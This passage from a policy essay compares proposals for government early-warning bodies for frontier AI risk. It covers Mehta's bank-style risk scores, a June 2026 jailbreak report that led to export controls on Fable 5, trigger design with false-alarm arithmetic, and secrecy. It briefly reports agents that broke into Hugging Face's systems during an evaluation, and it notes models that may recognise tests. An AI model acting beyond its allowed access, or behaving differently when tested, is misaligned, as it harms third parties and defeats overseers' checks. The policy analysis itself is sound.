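Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adds a system modelled on bank regulation to the 2024 clearinghouse. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks with riskier assets hold more capital. Mehta would similarly require more safeguards for riskier AI models, starting with those that companies use internally. The first score estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

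ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

ECAR, or "effective compute-at-risk", multiplies the computing used to train a model (*C*) by its autonomy (*A*) and by how many systems and people it can reach (*R*). *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1. If *C* is 100, *A* is 0.8 and *R* is 0.05 because the model runs in an isolated laboratory, the score is 4. If the company then connects the model to most of its software, *R* might rise to 0.5 and the score to 40, which would require tighter controls even though the model is the same.

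A second score counts the hours that testers have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. Mehta's illustrative access weights are 1 for testers with full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. If a company's own staff get an independence weight of 0.3, then 1,000 hours of their testing with full access count as 300. The same time from fully independent outsiders who can only send questions counts as 200. Raising the outsiders' access weight to 0.4 would reverse the order, so the ranking depends on weights that nobody has yet calibrated.

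The third score measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, which is hard to judge if the model recognises tests. Mehta admits that companies would have strong reasons to manipulate all three scores, as banks did with their risk estimates, and suggests standard scoring rules and outside audits.

The system would also watch for danger across the industry. For instance, if one jailbreak worked on models from two companies within a reporting period, the clearinghouse would treat it as a possible shared weakness, which no company could easily see alone. But AI has no equivalent of a bank's balance sheet to audit, or of a central bank that can rescue everyone if the safeguards fail.

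### What would have changed in June?

Under an indicator framework, the result would have depended on how the trigger was worded. The trigger "someone bypasses the safeguards of a covered model" would have been met and perhaps caused the same shutdown, but "a bypass gives attackers an ability that no public model offers" would not have been met if Anthropic's tests were right.

Hersman describes June as a "pickup game" in which the two sides had no shared facts and made up the rules as they went along. Her centre could have given Amazon, Anthropic and the government a place to compare Fable 5 with other models. But it could not have stopped the Commerce Department, and a centre that began with biology might not have handled the report. Her rules would also bar officials from using shared information to punish companies. Those rules would need to specify beforehand whether an emergency export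 control counts as punishment.

Fable 5 came out on a Tuesday and became unavailable that Friday, so Easterly's council might not have met in that time. The official who receives the council's assessments would have been more useful than a meeting, because he could have ordered CAISI to run the comparison that night, before anyone signed a letter.

CAISI seems to have already had the necessary skills. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, so distance from the decision-maker is a poor explanation for what happened. It isn't public whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick consulted CAISI first. Giving the director a legal right to advise the President would make that advice harder to skip, but wouldn't make the President more likely to accept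 it.

The initial version of Mehta's system would have missed the episode, because it covers only models inside companies and Fable 5 was already public. A later version might have sent Amazon's report to cyber experts with a prepared plan, such as blocking the technique while leaving the model running. In Mehta's American version, however, reports would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, so a company would be reporting its weaknesses to an agency that can take its product away.

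### Access, independence and dissent

Access to unreleased models matters because companies typically use their most advanced models internally before selling them, and may never sell some of them. The June order offers the government a chance to examine models shortly before release, which could miss these internal models entirely. Rosen and Covino think CAISI's agreements have a similar gap and want it to negotiate tests of internal models. Easterly's council would learn only what company staff chose to share. CAISI has the best starting position, but it would need very secure computers to hold a model's internals. Without them, it could become an attractive target for foreign spies.

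None of the designs is well protected from politics. The recent dismissals at ODNI show how exposed that office is, and the National Counterterrorism Center, Hersman's model, may face dismissals too. Easterly's decision-maker would work in the White House. CAISI depends on a commerce secretary and lost part of its safety role in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a law that would fix CAISI's duties and several years of its funding. Such a law would help, but Congress would have to pass it.

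Companies also have reason to fear the government. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove (2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mehta is unusual in treating the warning body itself as a possible threat. Mehta recommends legal limits on how officials may use reports, judicial review, and an expiry date, after which the system would end unless Congress renewed it.

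The opposite danger is that companies gain too much influence. On Easterly's council, they would help assess their own models and their competitors'. The council would benefit from Mehta's rule that a company's staff must step aside when a group discusses that company's report.

All five proposals contain too little about dissent. Easterly's assessments would at least include evidence against each scenario, but a committee that asks every week for the most dangerous plausible story will always find one. Each member could write down a probability before the discussion, and the report could show the whole range. This would take minutes and avoid the Watch Committee's habit of hiding disagreements behind agreed wording.

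The best arrangement is probably for CAISI to test the models, ODNI to follow foreign ones, and a small permanent staff to prepare the weekly assessment for one named official. That official would have to record a decision each time, even if it was to do nothing. The staff should be able to reach the National Security Council directly, so that a single reluctant official could not suppress the warning. None of these designs has been tried on AI, so this preference rests on one episode in June and on the history of military warning.

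### Will companies tell the government?

A company may keep quiet about anything that could lead to a lawsuit, a shutdown or an advantage for its competitors. This probably got worse in June 2026, when a report about one jailbreak led to two models being taken offline. The law can also discourage disclosure. Hersman points out that companies may break export-control law if they pass on findings about weapons, and may face antitrust complaints if they pool information. She wants legal protection for companies that share information in good faith.

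Protection alone would leave companies free to choose what to share. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, calls for independent examiners inside the companies and penalties for hiding known risks. A law could combine the two approaches by protecting what companies report promptly and penalizing concealment, but it would have to define "promptly".

Even a company willing to report incidents can't report those it hasn't noticed. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation that summer, they took more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible, according to the Oman Observer article. A warning body would therefore also need reports from victims.

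### Who can check a secret warning?

There is some justification for keeping the threshold and the test secret. If developers knew the exact threshold for a covered model, they could aim just below it, and publishing the test might teach attackers something. But because both are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA applies the threshold consistently or whether the test measures anything useful. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the scheme covered or who the trusted partners were.

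The June decision is still hard to examine. At a House hearing, lawmakers asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, what had prompted the letter to Anthropic. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report about Amazon's chief executive, according to S&P Global. The government could keep its tests secret and still publish, after a few months, the figures needed to calculate the false-alarm rate: how many warnings it received, what it did about each and how many turned out to be justified.

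Secrecy also affects allies. The June directive covered any foreign national, which on its face included the British testers who had just helped examine Fable 5. Hersman would link separate national bodies because a joint one would take too long to negotiate.

### When a trigger is wrong

A trigger can make officials act when they would rather wait, but it can also make them act on a false alarm. Suppose one in 50 reported jailbreaks gives attackers something new, and a trigger fires for 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 reports, it would fire for 18 dangerous jailbreaks and 98 harmless ones. If each firing shut a model down, about 84 per cent of the shutdowns would be unnecessary.

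It would be better if the first trigger only ordered a quick test. If the test confirmed 90 per cent of the dangerous jailbreaks flagged and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, and its errors were independent of the trigger's, about 16 dangerous jailbreaks and five harmless ones would remain. Restricting a model on that basis would be much easier to defend. Four of the original 20 dangerous jailbreaks would still get through, so the government would also need defences that don't depend on the trigger.

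The test needs a clear question. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The first criterion would have directed attention to the right comparison in June. But a company should not be the only one to score its own model, and the proposal does not set a score at which a government should act.

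A trigger for a case like Fable 5 might read: "If CAISI confirms within 48 hours that a jailbreak gives ordinary users a serious hacking ability that no freely available model provides, the Commerce Department may restrict the affected feature for 14 days." The department would have to give written reasons to extend the restriction. Officials would also have to keep updating the comparison with freely available models, because an ability that only one model has in June may be available in a free model by December.
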